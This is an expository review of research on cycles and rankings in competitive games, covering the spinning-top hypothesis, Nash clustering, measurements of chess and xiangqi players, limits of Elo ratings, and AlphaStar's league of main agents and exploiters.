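These are worst cases, constructed to defeat a particular rule, and they don't show that PSRO is slow on games people care about. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless designed an algorithm in response. In each round it trains several candidates against different mixtures, estimates the population exploitability after adding each one, and keeps the candidate that lowers it most. With the same number of training games, it reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO on several benchmarks. In large games the exploitability estimates rely on trained exploiters, so they can be too low.

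## Nine games measured: the spinning-top shape

Naive self-play cycles in the disc game, yet self-play produced superhuman programs in chess and Go. Perhaps the games people choose to play have some structure that theorists' examples lack. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that a game people enjoy has few cycles among its best strategies, few among its worst, and an enormous number in between. Drawn with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, such a game looks like a spinning top. They call it a Game of Skill.

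If games do have a spinning-top shape, changing the opponents could change a ranking of middling players a lot but would barely change a ranking of champions.

### Progress and style

Czarnecki and colleagues start from two things that keep people interested in a game. One is progress, since people who practise need to start beating less experienced players. The other is variety of style. Some chess openings do well against certain others without being better in general, so two equally strong players can have a lopsided record against each other.

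To explain the narrow top, the paper also claims that style matters less and less as players improve, until skill decides nearly everything, but it asserts this more than it derives it. The bottom is narrow because the strategies there try to lose, and very few strategies manage to lose to everyone.

Rock-paper-scissors has different styles of play, but players can't progress from weaker strategies to stronger ones. Czarnecki and colleagues say that people essentially never play it on its own as a test of skill unless they know something about the opponent, though the Toronto championship, which drew 495 entrants, may be a counterexample.

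### Cycles built out of signals

Their main theorem, Theorem 1, concerns how long cycles can get. A game is "n-bit communicative" if each player can use their opening moves as a code to send the other n bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes unreachable. The theorem applies to any such game and any table of wins, draws and losses with 2ⁿ rows and columns (rounded down) in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The game then contains a set of strategies whose results against one another are exactly that table.

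The proof builds the strategies:

1. Number the strategies and write each number in binary.
2. Each strategy opens with the moves that spell out its own number, and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. Each strategy looks up the pair of numbers in the table, which is part of its instructions.
4. Both strategies then follow an agreed line of play that leads to the result in the table.

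Two bits give four strategies, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the table lists a win for 01 over 10, then 10 is designed to lose when it identifies 01 as its opponent. The table can contain any results, including a cycle through all four strategies.

Tic-Tac-Toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2^5.58 is a little under 48, some set of Tic-Tac-Toe strategies can produce any 47-by-47 table of results. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues give each player half of the 19×19 board, which is 180 points with the centre left over. A player can fill those points in 180! orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits, and either player can still resign afterwards, so both results remain possible. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. They count 36,000 bits for ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota 2 or Quake, assuming one bit per action and 60 actions a second.

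Rock-paper-scissors carries 0 bits, because the first move settles the result. Its cycle is real, but the theorem has nothing to do with it.

### What the theorem leaves open

Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would use these signalling strategies to win. They place them in the middle of the top only by arguing informally that such strategies aim neither to win nor to lose. They write in the abstract that they prove the geometry exists for a wide class of games, but correctly acknowledge in the body that the theorem does not prove this.

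In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Reviewer 1 objected that almost any game with enough moves has these long cycles, including games with random results, so the cycles can hardly explain what makes a game interesting. Czarnecki and colleagues answered that long cycles are only one property of the shape. They also said that interesting games have the shape, but that a game with the shape need not be interesting.

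The length of the longest cycle is a poor measure of how cyclic a game is. The paper's cycle comes from a table in which each strategy beats every lower-numbered one, except that strategy 1 beats the last. For Tic-Tac-Toe, the table has 47 strategies and 1,081 pairings. The cycle passes through all 47 strategies, but a simple ranking would correctly predict the winner in 1,080 of the pairings.

Trainers still have a reason to care about strategies that no person would use. Training algorithms search for any strategy that satisfies the stated goal, and Czarnecki and colleagues point out that the algorithms sometimes settle on a very weak one. Human players found exploits of this sort in OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program. Despite the objection, Reviewer 1 thought the theorem captured something about reinforcement learning. An agent that trains against a deterministic opponent learns to win only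 along the line of play the opponent follows, so a method that stores old opponents might need to store exponentially many.

### Nash clustering by hand

To measure the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues used Nash clustering to divide strategies into levels. They found an equilibrium of the payoff matrix and put every strategy it used into the first cluster. Then they removed those strategies, solved the remaining game to get the second cluster, and continued until no strategies remained. A game can have several equilibria, so they always chose the most evenly spread one, which makes the clustering unique.

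Take rock, paper and scissors, and add two weaker strategies, D and E. All three throws beat D, and all four of the others beat E:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The equilibrium gives rock, paper and scissors a third of the weight each and gives none to D and E, which lose to all three. The first cluster is {rock, paper, scissors}. Once those three are removed, D beats E, so the equilibrium is to play D and the second cluster is {D}. The third is {E}. The order of the clusters represents skill, and the size of each represents how much cycling there is at that level, so this game is wide at the top and narrow below.

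By Theorem 2, the relative population performance of a higher cluster against a lower one is never negative, which justifies the order. This holds for whole clusters, but a member of a lower cluster can still beat a member of a higher one. Suppose D beat scissors but still lost to rock and paper. D would average −1/3 against the equilibrium mixture, so it would stay in the second cluster.

Among the 47 Tic-Tac-Toe strategies, number 47 beats number 46, which beats number 1, which beats number 47, and the equilibrium mixes these three equally. Each of the other 44 strategies forms its own cluster. These clusters seem a much fairer measure of cycling than a cycle of length 47. But a high cluster can evidently include a strategy that loses to nearly all the others. Strategy 1 loses to 45 of the other 46 but is in the top cluster because it beats number 47, the strongest.

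### When beating the population is real progress

A new agent that beats the current population may be an improvement or just the next step round a cycle. By Theorem 3, if the population includes every member of some cluster, any agent that beats the whole population belongs to a higher cluster and is therefore an improvement.

If the new agent belonged to the same cluster or a lower one, it would have been available when the procedure solved for that cluster's equilibrium. Since it beats every member of the cluster, its average score against the equilibrium mixture would be positive. But in a symmetric zero-sum game, no available agent can score above 0 against an equilibrium. So the procedure must have removed the new agent earlier, as part of a higher cluster.

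The condition requires beating every member, not just winning on average. Against rock, paper and two copies of scissors, rock would win on average without being a real improvement.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove a result about simpler games in which strategies fall into layers, and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one. From bottom to top, the layers get wider and then narrower. A trainer keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with an agent that beats every current member. The population reaches the top layer as long as it is at least as large as the widest layer it has to climb through.

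In Go, that guarantee is impractical for an agent that starts at the bottom. A cycle cannot cross between layers, so if Go were layered in this way, one layer would have to hold the entire cycle of 2^1000 strategies. The result is more useful for agents that start above the bulge, where the layers get narrower and smaller populations are enough. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, well-chosen network designs and imitation of human games all start an agent high up. That would explain why self-play was enough for programs with strong search in chess and Go, while AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, needed a league of opponents. The explanation is attractive, but it assumes that the hypothesis is true and that each project found roughly the best agent possible. Reviewer 1 called the idea fascinating and wanted to see it tested.

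### A thousand agents per game

Computing a complete payoff matrix is infeasible even for Tic-Tac-Toe, which has more than 10^567 deterministic strategies that behave differently. Czarnecki and colleagues instead sampled strategies for a set of games in OpenSpiel, a software library for game research, using two standard tree search methods. Alpha-beta search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations. They varied the search depth and the number of simulations to get agents of different strength, and the random seeds to get different agents at each strength. They also included alpha-beta agents that try to lose.

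"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested about 1,000 agents per game. The study played the agents against one another, removed duplicates, and applied Nash clustering to the resulting table. It reports the spinning-top shape in all nine games it counts as real-world, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Quoridor on a 4×4 board and StarCraft II, though the StarCraft agents came from a different source. In Go on a 3×3 board, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank quickly toward weaker and stronger play. The top clusters still had more than one member, so even on a board this small the best play needed some variety.

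They then tested how large a population has to be. They started with the k weakest agents and, at each step, replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. They chose this pessimistic rule to offset their sample's bias toward strong strategies.

A game with four strategies shows what the test measures. Weak rock, weak paper and weak scissors form the usual cycle, and a master strategy beats all three.

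- With k = 1, the population starts as weak rock. Weak paper and the master both beat it, and the procedure picks weak paper because it is weaker. Weak scissors comes next, then weak rock again, and the master never gets in.
- With k = 2, the population starts as weak rock and weak paper. Weak paper has a positive average against that pair, so the procedure adds a second copy of it. Weak scissors then beats the two copies, and the cycle continues at half the speed.
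- With k = 3, the population starts with all three weak strategies. Each of them averages 0, so only the master qualifies. Within two more steps the whole population consists of masters.

The critical size here is three, the number of strategies in the weak cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues saw a similar change in the sampled games. Small populations cycled, while larger ones improved but then got stuck in cycles at a mediocre level. Above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost all experiments. Reviewer 1 particularly praised this result, and it is probably the most useful finding in the paper. However, the procedure requires only a positive average, so it doesn't quite test Theorem 3.

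The theorists' games behaved differently. A game that follows the Elo formula exactly needs a population of only one, but no population size stopped the cycling in the disc game. In Blotto the clusters kept getting bigger toward the top, because an unexploitable player has to mix evenly over every reordering of a division of coins, and stronger play requires mixing over more strategies. Its shape is therefore closer to a cone standing on its point. Czarnecki and colleagues consider this good in a research problem but bad in a pastime, since people find it hard to randomise over so many options.

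### How much of the shape comes from the sample

Cluster size depends on which agents researchers include in the table, so it has the same problem as a ranking by average score. Adding a second scissors to rock, paper and scissors increases the cluster from three members to four. Deleting exact duplicates fixes this case, but near-duplicates can still count separately. If a researcher draws more seeds at middling depths than at great depths, the middle of the spinning top may look wider for that reason alone.

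Sampling can even remove cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that, apart from borderline cases, a sample from the disc game is fully cyclic if the agents surround the centre and fully transitive otherwise. Suppose three agents are on the rim at angles of 0°, 40° and 80°. The payoff between two agents on the rim is the sine of the angle from one to the other, so the agent at 0° beats both of the others, and the agent at 40° beats the one at 80°. Someone who saw only these three would conclude that the disc game rewards skill. Adding a fourth agent at 230° creates a cycle, because it beats the agent at 0° and loses to the one at 80°.

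The narrow top could be an effect of this kind. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that populations of similar agents tend toward a strict ranking when payoffs change smoothly with the agents' traits. As the agents bunch together, the expected squared size of the transitive part of their results shrinks in proportion to the square of the spread, while that of the cyclic part shrinks at least as fast as the fourth power. If strong agents resemble one another more than middling ones do, the top of the sample will look orderly however cyclic the full game is.

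But cycles can survive however tightly the agents cluster around an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, where small changes to a strategy bring no first-order gain. In the disc game, for example, three agents on even a tiny circle around the centre still form a cycle. It is also unclear how well the theory fits search programs on a small board, whose results can change abruptly when they search one move deeper. Cebra and Strang's result is best read as an alternative explanation for the narrow top, one the sampled games can't rule out.

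The bottom of the shape depends more obviously on which agents are sampled. Reviewer 3 questioned the value of agents that try to lose, since nobody would build one for real use, and suggested that an agent playing at random would be a more natural floor. Without the deliberate losers, the shape might be closer to a cone than a spinning top. This makes little difference to training, where the upper half matters.

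Reviewer 1 raised the more basic concern that a table of random winners might give the same bell curve. Part of this can be checked by hand. If a coin decides every pairing among 1,000 agents, the share of opponents that each agent beats follows a very narrow bell curve, and about 95% of the agents beat between 47% and 53% of the others. But the equilibrium of such a table uses half of the agents on average, and the rest form another random table, so successive clusters have roughly 500, 250 and 125 members. Because the clusters are largest at the top, noise alone does not produce a spinning top by this measure.

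Deep games with random results at the end of each line of play are a harder case, because strategies that share many moves also share many results. In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues show that random games with both a transitive and a cyclic component have the spinning-top shape. Reviewer 1 replied that it was still unknown whether random deep games have both components, and suggested experiments to find out.

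### StarCraft and the other evidence

StarCraft II is by far the largest of the nine games, and its agents were not sampled by the method used for the other eight. Its table has about 900 agents, all produced while training AlphaStar, and Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the resulting shape reflects that training process, not the underlying game. Another referee, Reviewer 2, noticed that the fitted curve looked tight for Quoridor and rather poor for AlphaStar. So the direct evidence about StarCraft is weak, and the evidence about Go comes from a 3×3 board.

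Bertrand and colleagues later reanalysed the same tables by splitting each one into a sum of disc games and checking whether the largest was transitive. Go and AlphaStar came out mostly transitive, while Blotto and Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker, came out cyclic. This agrees with the original paper's classification of the games, but it adds little independent support, because two of the three researchers also worked on the original paper and the agents are the same. The analysis also measures each game as a whole, so it doesn't test whether cycles are most common at middling skill levels.

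*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on Chinese chess, both report a similar shape in records of human games. These records give the hypothesis better support because nobody generated them to test it.

In its meta-review, NeurIPS called the paper "borderline" but accepted it because its perspective might lead to new ideas. Reviewer 3 was still opposed. Reviewer 1 had said that the findings might be peculiar to board games and video games and might not carry over to other strategic interactions. Czarnecki and colleagues agreed in their response and promised to state this in the final version, but the main text of the published paper does not include such a statement.

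Reviewer 3's main complaint was that the paper gave no practical advice. Czarnecki and colleagues answered that the populations needed are much larger than those in common use. Later work complicates that advice. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) describes a version of PSRO that rewards new agents for behaving differently from existing ones, and reports that it achieved the best results of any method compared on the AlphaStar table, with fewer than 50 of the 888 available agents. Its exploitability kept falling toward zero as the population grew, while the rival methods stalled because they kept rediscovering strategies they already had. This fits Theorem 3 rather well, since the theorem requires a population to cover a cluster and duplicate strategies add no coverage.

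### One ranking at the top, several below

In the spinning-top picture, a single ranking is nearly enough for the strongest agents. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives a chess example that ranks 56 snapshots of the program AlphaZero, taken from the beginning to the end of its training. The ranking method, α-Rank, models a population in which agents that do well replace others, and scores each agent by its share of the long-run population. The four highest-scoring snapshots all came from the last 7% of training and together made up 94% of that population. But a snapshot from 93.9% of the way through training ranked above one from 98.7%, and one from 86.4% ranked fifth, ahead of several with more training. All 56 came from the same program, so their similarity may explain some of the order.

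Elo can misrank players even when they form a perfect hierarchy. Bertrand and colleagues give a family of three-player examples. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best because it is favored against both opponents. But if every pair plays equally often, player 2 wins 1.40 games for every 1.10 that player 1 wins, so the fitted Elo ratings put player 2 first. Player 2 ranks higher only because it beats the weak player 3 more often, and player 1 would rank first if player 3 were removed.

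Lower down, the problem is the cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites the spinning-top result as a reason not to trust Elo for comparing agents, since so much of a real game's strategy space is highly cyclic. This affects trainers more than tournament organisers, because an agent that will eventually be strong usually has to pass through the wide part of the game first. There, it can meet the objective "beat the current opponent" indefinitely without improving, and whether it gets out depends on which opponents the trainer has kept.

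## Chess and xiangqi: how cyclic is human play?

Most of the evidence for the spinning-top shape came from search programs that researchers set to play at every level, including some that tried to lose. Human game records are a better test of whether cycles matter among players who want to win, and they include styles that weakened programs miss. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Ricky Sanjaya, Jun Wang and Yaodong Yang cite earlier work showing that Stockfish, a strong chess program, imitates weak human players poorly even when it can look only a few moves ahead.

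### From game records to a payoff matrix

Sanjaya and colleagues collected more than a billion games from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS). They analysed far fewer, sampling 120,000 Lichess games from each month, or 1.44 million for a full year.

Most pairs of people on these sites have never played each other, so a matrix with a row for each person would be almost empty. Sanjaya and colleagues instead treated each narrow band of Elo ratings as one strategy. For every pair of bands, they:

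1. averaged the results of the games in which the first band had white, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1;
2. did the same for the games in which the first band had black;
3. averaged the two figures, so that the advantage of moving first cancelled out;
4. used the Elo formula's prediction wherever a figure was missing.

They measured cycling in two ways. One was the size of the Nash clusters. The other was the number of three-strategy cycles that pass through each band, which they got by writing 1 wherever the row beats the column and 0 everywhere else, and then cubing the matrix. For rock-paper-scissors, the matrix before cubing is:

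| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself counts two-step routes. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, so the squared matrix has a 1 in rock's row and paper's column. Multiplying again adds the step from paper back to rock, so the cubed matrix has a 1 in rock's row and rock's column. All three diagonal entries are 1 because one cycle passes through each throw. A fourth strategy that lost to all three would have a 0 on the diagonal. Sanjaya and colleagues stop at three steps because higher powers eventually count routes that visit a strategy twice, such as two laps of the same triangle.

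Both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, in every year of Lichess games from 2013 to 2020 and in the FICS games from 2019. More players have ratings in this range than in any other. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles are one reason so many players get stuck there, since someone who learns to beat one style can still lose to another, and they recommend studying a wider variety of openings. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that the measures peak in the same range as the number of players.

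They also repeated the population test from the spinning-top study, starting with the weakest bands. Training reached the top when the population had at least 50 bands, about the size of the largest clusters.

### Cycles between rating bands

A rating band is a group of players rather than a single strategy. If three players rated 1500 beat one another in a perfect cycle, the matrix doesn't record it because all three are in the same band. The method instead detects cases where a lower-rated group beats a higher-rated one on average.

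Luck can also produce such cycles. Suppose three bands are spaced 10 Elo points apart and the Elo formula is exactly right. The top band beats the middle one by only 0.029 per game and the bottom one by 0.058. With 100 games per pairing, each measured average is typically off by about 0.1, so the three results form a cycle about 21% of the time, compared with 25% if each pairing were decided by a coin flip. Even with 1,000 games per pairing, a false cycle appears about 5% of the time.

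The rule for missing results has the opposite effect. Elo predictions always agree with a ranking, so three bands that never played each other cannot form a cycle. Missing results are most likely at the two ends of the scale, where there are few players, so the rule may account for some of the narrowing there. The pattern is stable, since it appears in every year and on both sites, but an artefact of the method would recur in the same way.

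### Ten thousand games of xiangqi

Yang Li and colleagues applied this method to xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in *JiangJun*. They used more than 10,000 human games from the site PlayOK and again found the largest clusters at middling ratings. Three-strategy cycles were most common among bands with average win rates between 40% and 60%. The sample is small for this purpose. For example, 100 bands would make 4,950 pairings, with only about two games for each.

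Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three snapshots, labelled black, red and blue, of a xiangqi program that trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Black beat red in 62% of games, red beat blue in 54%, and blue beat black in 63%. (The text gives red as the winner of the last pairing, but this would contradict the first result.) Each pairing had at least 100 games. Red's win over blue is weak evidence, because if two players were equal, a given side would still score 54 or better in about a quarter of 100-game matches.

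JiangJun trains against an equilibrium mixture of its predecessors, as in the Nash version of PSRO. An exploiter trained against JiangJun won 8.41% of its games, while one trained against the AlphaZero-style program won 25.53%. This is more direct evidence than the human records that the choice of training opponents matters in xiangqi. However, JiangJun also won more than 85% of its games against the AlphaZero-style program, so it may have been harder to exploit because it was stronger overall, not because it had fewer specific weaknesses.

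### Ordered but not additive

Bertrand and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that real-world games are "transitive, not additive". They mean that players can usually be ranked, but the gaps between their Elo ratings don't add up as the formula requires.

Under the Elo formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A has odds of 7 to 3 against B, and B has the same odds against C, then A's odds against C must be 49 to 9, or an 84% chance of winning. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) gives a simple game that breaks this rule. Three players use only rock and scissors, and a coin flip decides ties. A throws rock 90% of the time, B 50%, and C 10%.

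| Pairing | Actual win probability | Fitted Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 73% |
| B against C | 70% | 73% |
| A against C | 90% | 87% |

There is no cycle, and A is the best of the three. If every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks them correctly, about 169 points apart, but gets all three probabilities wrong.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency c. The probability that player i beats player j is then

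σ(cᵢcⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

As long as every consistency is positive, the player with the greater strength is the favourite, so the strengths give a ranking. Higher consistency makes a player more likely to beat weaker opponents and more likely to lose to stronger ones. If every consistency is 1, the formula reduces to Elo.

In the rock-and-scissors game, strengths of 1.10, 0 and −1.10 with consistencies of 1, 0.77 and 1 reproduce all three probabilities exactly. B, who throws at random, has the lowest consistency, as expected. A strength and a consistency for each player can fit any three players who have a clear order, so the exact fit doesn't test the method.

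If no choice of positive consistencies works, the two numbers become coordinates in a disc game and describe a cycle. Describing a game with both a ranking and cycles takes several such pairs. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of the pairs can describe a ranking, so the rest describe cycles.

They tested the method by hiding 20% of the results in a table and predicting them from the rest. On artificial games that mixed an Elo game with a disc game, they measured the average squared error of the predicted probabilities:

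| Game | Elo | One pair of numbers | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Elo, half disc | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.0025 |
| One quarter Elo, three quarters disc | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| Disc only | 0.079 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

One pair of numbers per player hardly helps when a game is an even mixture of ranking and cycle, because the pair can describe either one but not both. On the tables from the spinning-top study, Bertrand and colleagues' method predicted hidden results better on average than an earlier multi-number version of Elo, while using fewer numbers per player. Its biggest gains over Elo were in cyclic games such as Blotto. They could not explain why extra numbers didn't help in Connect Four or on a small Quoridor board.

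They also analysed more than 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, every consistency was positive. StarCraft II tournament records looked less orderly than chess, even among pairs who had played more than 200 games.

The chess result suggests that strong players who try to win fit a single order fairly well, which weakens the argument that cycles leave "win more" undefined for them. The result is still consistent with the peak that Sanjaya and colleagues found, because the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles among elite players and this sample contains nobody rated near 1500. Smaller cyclic components may also remain, since Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if its largest component gives a ranking.

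It doesn't rescue the single rating, though. The rock-and-scissors players have a perfect order, and one number each still can't describe their results.

### Ratings that depend on the schedule

Hamilton and colleagues prove that unless a game is exactly additive, there are always two match schedules that lead to different final Elo ratings, even with unlimited games and players whose ability never changes. This is a more serious problem than misstating some probabilities by a few points.

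Their proof uses schedules with no loops, because Elo can then match every observed result exactly. If A and C never meet in the rock-and-scissors game, Elo rates A 147 points above B and B 147 points above C, which puts A 294 points above C. If A and C play each other but A and B never meet, Elo rates A 382 points above C.

The choice of opponents can also change the order of the ranking, even without a cycle. In the earlier example from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If players 1 and 2 never meet, Elo compares them only through player 3 and puts player 2 about 477 points ahead, although player 1 would win most of their games. If players 2 and 3 never meet, player 1 ranks first and the other two tie.

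Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested Elo's assumptions on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft. They fitted ratings to half of the games and then checked whether those ratings improved a model fitted to the other half. If the Elo formula were right and ability were constant, the extra ratings would not help. They helped in six datasets but not in the other two, which cover the card game Hearthstone and comparisons of language models. For those two, Tang and colleagues report that the formula failed a different version of the test. Rejecting the formula doesn't prove that the games have cycles, because results can also depart from it in a game without cycles or when players improve.

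Even so, Elo often predicted the next game better than more flexible ratings. In tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and renju (a relative of five-in-a-row), it beat a rating that gives each player several numbers. In chess and Go, that rating did slightly better than Elo, but TrueSkill, which also ranks players by a single number, beat both.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. A flexible model has more numbers to learn, and most players don't play enough games for it to learn them. The Hearthstone results support this explanation, because the multi-number rating did better on a dataset that compares only 27 types of deck, with more than 4,600 games each.

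This is a good practical defence of Elo as a predictor, but Elo's ranking of players can still depend on who plays whom. Tang and colleagues consider the case where each stronger player does at least as well as each weaker one against every opponent. They show that Elo eventually finds the true order if every pair is equally likely to meet, but can get it wrong with arbitrary matchmaking. Online chess sites try to match players of similar rating, so their pairings aren't random.

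### The same game with different players

Hamilton and colleagues also offer a measure of how cyclic a set of results is. They convert each win probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and collect these in an advantage matrix. They then split the matrix into a transitive and a cyclic part, in the same way that Balduzzi and colleagues split a game. The measure is

I = (1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the transitive part)

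where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value below 1 means that the transitive part is larger.

For the three players who use rock and scissors, I is about 0.31. Suppose instead that three players each favour a different throw, using it two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth. Each player then beats the next 62.5% of the time, the transitive part is zero, and I is about 2.25. Both groups play the same game, so the difference comes entirely from how they play. A figure for "how cyclic chess is" would likewise describe a particular group of players.

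Versions of this approach already exist for sports. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) applies the Hamilton measure to individual matches, using the two players and their common opponents. *Ranking football teams via the higher-order decomposition of performance networks* (2026) measures the cyclic share of the whole on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports that performance statistics with smaller cyclic shares gave rankings closer to the league table.

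The cyclic part can be present without producing an actual cycle. Cebra and Strang show that three players cannot form a cycle unless the cyclic part makes up more than a third of the total squared advantage. For the rock-and-scissors players, that share is about 1.3%.

They explain hierarchy by noting that any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Among very similar players, advantage is therefore almost a straight-line function of their traits, which amounts to a difference between two ratings. As a group's members become more alike, the chance that the group contains no cycles approaches 1, except around the interior equilibria where cycles survive. People who learned chess from the same books and openings may therefore form a neat ranking even if very different styles of play would produce cycles.

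Players with similar ratings can still have different traits. One may reach 1500 through sharp attacks and another through patient endgames. Matching players by rating removes most of the difference in skill between opponents but leaves the difference in style, so cycles and luck account for a larger share of the results.

Telling real cycles from those produced by luck takes many games. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, found that 34 of the 35 characters in a Street Fighter dataset took part in at least one three-way cycle. But the dataset has 5,000 records for 595 pairings, or about eight per pairing, and coin flips would also put practically every character in a cycle. *Who is a Better Player* (2025), where language models played five board games, reports many cycles in every game except chess, after only three rounds of all-play-all.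 Coin flips aren't quite a fair comparison, though, because real players differ in ability, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) points out. A better benchmark would be the number of cycles that luck produces among players with a true ranking.

Requiring more games per pair reduces the noise, but it also changes which players are studied. The Lichess players who had met more than 80 times were a small and unusual group, selected partly by the site's matchmaking and partly by their own taste for rematches. In simulations, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair for their measure to get close to its true value, and few people play one opponent that often.

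## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's league of opponents

An agent in training learns from its opponents, so the choice of opponents influences what it becomes good at. DeepMind used this deliberately in 2019, when it trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player sees only what their own units can see. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings.

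Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a training run in which every agent scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The engineers gave agents different jobs mainly by varying their opponents. In DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019), the team wrote that "playing to win is insufficient".

### Main agents and exploiters

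The team compared its method to the way people practise. A StarCraft player who wants to improve may ask a friend to play one attack over and over to expose a weakness, even if that attack would fail against everyone else.

DeepMind called its population of agents the league. Main agents trained to beat every agent in it, and they later played people. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The system periodically saved a copy of an agent, which stayed in the league as an opponent but did not learn further.

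| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all frozen players | Mainly the current main agents | All frozen players |
| When the system saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
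| Reset after saving | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

A main agent played 35% of its games in self-play against current main agents and 50% against all frozen players. The other 15% were against older main agents it could no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there were none, those games went to self-play instead.

A new main exploiter would lose nearly every game against a main agent and learn little. When its chance of winning was below 20%, it could instead play older copies of the main agents, mostly ones near its own level. A reset returned an exploiter to a network that imitated human players, so it had to look for a weakness from scratch instead of refining its attack on the last one.

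The 12 agents trained for 44 days, each with 16,000 games running at once, and left almost 900 saved players.

Exploiters play to win too, so DeepMind's slogan is a little misleading. Vinyals and colleagues write that the three kinds of agent differ only in whom they face, when the system copies them and how likely it is to reset them. Those differences alone made the main agents generalists and the exploiters specialists. The league is therefore unusually direct evidence that the score of a zero-sum game doesn't determine what kind of player it produces. Vinyals and colleagues also counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone.

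### Choosing opponents by how often they win

DeepMind found that fictitious self-play, with its even mixture of earlier agents, didn't produce strong StarCraft agents and wasted many games on easy opponents. Vinyals and colleagues replaced the even mixture with prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP, which picks opponents by how often they beat the learner. Let x_B be the learner's probability of beating a frozen player B. The chance that B is the next opponent is

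P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum covers every candidate C, and f is a weighting function that the engineers choose. Their default was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so as p increases. They used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours even matches, for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

Suppose a learner beats three frozen players, A, B and C, in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With the weighting f(x) = 1 − x, where x is the learner's win rate against a player, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. These add up to 1.4, so the learner plays C next with probability 0.8/1.4, or 57%.

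| Weighting | Chance of facing A | Chance of facing B | Chance of facing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Suppose the learner can make only one improvement. It can raise its win rate against A from 90% to 99%, against B from 50% to 56%, or against C from 20% to 25%. The next table shows how many percentage points each option would add to its win rate in training.

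| Weighting | Improve against A | Improve against B | Improve against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 − x | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| (1 − x)² | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| x(1 − x) | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

With even weighting, the learner does best by winning even more often against an opponent it already beats. Weighting each opponent by 1 − x, where x is the learner's probability of beating that opponent, makes it work on its worst match-up, and weighting by x(1 − x) makes it work on the closest one. An engineer could describe any of these as training the agent to win more.

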